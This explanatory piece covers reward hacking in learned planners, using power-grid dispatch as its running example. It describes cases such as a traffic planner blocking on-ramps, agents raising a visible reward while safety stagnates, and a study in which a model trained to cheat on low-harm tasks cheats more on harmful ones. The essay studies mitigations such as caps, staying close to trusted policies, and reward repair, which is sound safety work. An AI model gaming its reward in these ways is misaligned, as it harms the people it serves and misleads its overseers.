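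A planner that only sets generator outputs can't edit a test or write a misleading report, but it can still exploit the physical model or the reward. Simulated controllers therefore provide closer evidence. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a learned planner that directed a few self-driving cars to improve traffic. Its designers wanted shorter journeys but rewarded higher average speed. The planner blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway move freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. A grid planner rewarded for average reliability could similarly leave a remote village without power if that raised the average.

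More training doesn't fix a reward that leaves out part of the objective. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in small simulated worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the visible reward, while the hidden safety measure stayed the same or got worse.

Tolerating minor cheating may also lead to more serious cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment in which training a model to cheat on tasks with little potential for harm made it cheat successfully much more often on seriously harmful ones. The experiment used 8,993 artificial tasks that told the model how the reward worked, so it shows that the habit can spread but provides little evidence of how quickly it would spread in a control room.

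### Adding rules after incidents

The most familiar remedy is to investigate what went wrong and add a rule. After the 150 MW blackout, engineers would extend the monitor's check to cover the three steps after a failure, which would lower the limit to 130 MW. The planner could not cause that blackout again as long as the new model was accurate.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) tests this approach in a simulated cleaning task with a deliberate gap between the stated reward and the real goal. It adds a constraint aimed at that gap. This makes it possible to measure the constraint's effect exactly, but real designers don't know in advance where the gap is. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that constraints in general shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the right constraints.

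Each new rule also makes the planner switch to the next cheapest option, which may expose another gap. With the transfer capped at 130 MW, a planner might start running the generator in A at its limit every hour of the year, and maintenance staff might be the first to notice. Learning from incidents works well for frequent, minor harms such as wear, but poorly for blackouts, because a blackout has to happen before anyone can learn from it.

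### Narrowing the planner's authority

Operators can limit the harm from an unknown gap by restricting how far the planner can move from a setting they trust. Suppose they trust a transfer of 120 MW and let the planner change it by at most 10 MW in either direction. Even with the flawed monitor, the planner can then send at most 130 MW, which avoids the danger above that level even if nobody foresaw it.

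The cap has to be measured from a fixed dispatch that operators trust. If it only limits the change from one command to the next, the planner can go from 120 to 150 MW in three steps. But if operators had trusted only a 100 MW transfer, the same cap would stop the planner at 110 MW and cost $600 an hour more than a safe transfer of 130 MW.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why limits of this kind can work. If a planner improves the listed attributes and leaves all others unchanged, every gain in its score is a real gain. But it is hard to specify that an attribute should stay unchanged when nobody has thought to list it. Limiting how much the planner changes the grid overall is a rough substitute, since it protects unlisted attributes as well as listed ones, but it also blocks useful changes.

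Another option is to let people revise the objective regularly. With no further assumptions, the only safe choice is still to switch the planner off immediately, because it might destroy something valuable for a tiny improvement in its score. Regular revision can work if the planner wastes nothing, meaning that it sacrifices an unlisted attribute only to improve a listed one. People can then list the attributes that currently matter most to them for the resources those attributes use. The planner's early changes make people better off, and they can choose a new set of attributes before further changes do harm.

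This requires the planner to change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and to leave them able to change its objective. Monthly revisions might control wear on a transformer, which builds up over years, but they would come far too late to prevent the blackout in the two-line example, which develops in 15 minutes.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more flexible limit. They start with a base policy, an existing way of operating that people trust. In dispatch, this could be the current software and its operators. The written reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with what people really want in the situations the base policy normally encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a worse real outcome than the base policy.

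The correlation can break down in unfamiliar situations. Among human drivers, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys, but human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a planner for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. Let *r* be the correlation, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

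true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here χ² measures how much the planner's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. For example, if *r* is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.5 and χ² is 0.36, the true gain is at least 0.175. If χ² is 1 instead, the lower bound is −0.125, so the planner might perform worse than the base policy.

Suppose operators in the two-line example have historically sent 120 MW in 90% of steps and 130 MW in the rest. A planner that splits its time equally between them has a χ² of about 1.8, and one that always sends 130 MW has a χ² of 9. The theorem gives no guarantee for a planner that ever sends 150 MW, because the operators never did. Limiting χ² therefore protects operators from a danger they haven't identified, as long as their past behaviour avoided it.

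The method worked well in two of three simulated control problems. Besides traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues tested pandemic restrictions, with a reward that ignored some political costs, and insulin doses for diabetes, with a reward that put too much weight on the price of insulin. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, where higher (less negative) is better:

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
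|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Optimise the proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Optimise the proxy, stay close to the base policy | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| Optimise the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in all three. Staying close to the base policy achieved about 85% of the improvement possible with the true reward for traffic and insulin, but only 11% for the pandemic, probably because good pandemic policies differ much more from the base policy. On a grid, the method would suit small adjustments to a sound dispatch better than a complete redesign.

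The effect of keeping a planner close to a base policy depends on whether their actions or the states they reach are compared. Language-model training commonly compares action probabilities, which are easier to calculate, but for insulin this method did slightly worse than the base policy. Giving a little less insulin each time changes each action only slightly, but gradually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states reached detects this accumulated harm.

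Two weaknesses matter for critical infrastructure. The guarantee covers average reward, so a planner could improve the average and still cause a rare blackout, which a shield with an accurate model would prevent. The right strength for the penalty also depends on *r*, which nobody can measure directly when part of the true objective is unwritten. In the experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, a choice that grid operators could not make so easily.

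Human feedback might help correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy does. But people can give useful feedback only about effects they notice, and wear inside a transformer may go unnoticed for years.

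### Treating the objective as uncertain

A planner can also treat its reward as an estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the reward gap as the written reward minus the true one. Since nobody can observe the true reward, the method gives less weight to rewards in situations where a large gap seems likely.

Suppose an hour at a line's emergency rating saves $500, and three engineers estimate the wear at $100, $200 and $900. Based on the average estimate, the hour appears to be worth a net $100. A cautious planner would respond to the disagreement by avoiding the emergency rating or requesting a better estimate. Over time, these requests could show operators which parts of the objective they need to write down.

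Disagreement among the engineers reveals an omission only if at least one of them has partly noticed it. If all three forget how slowly the generators respond after a failure, they will all approve 150 MW, and their answers will give the planner no evidence of the omission.
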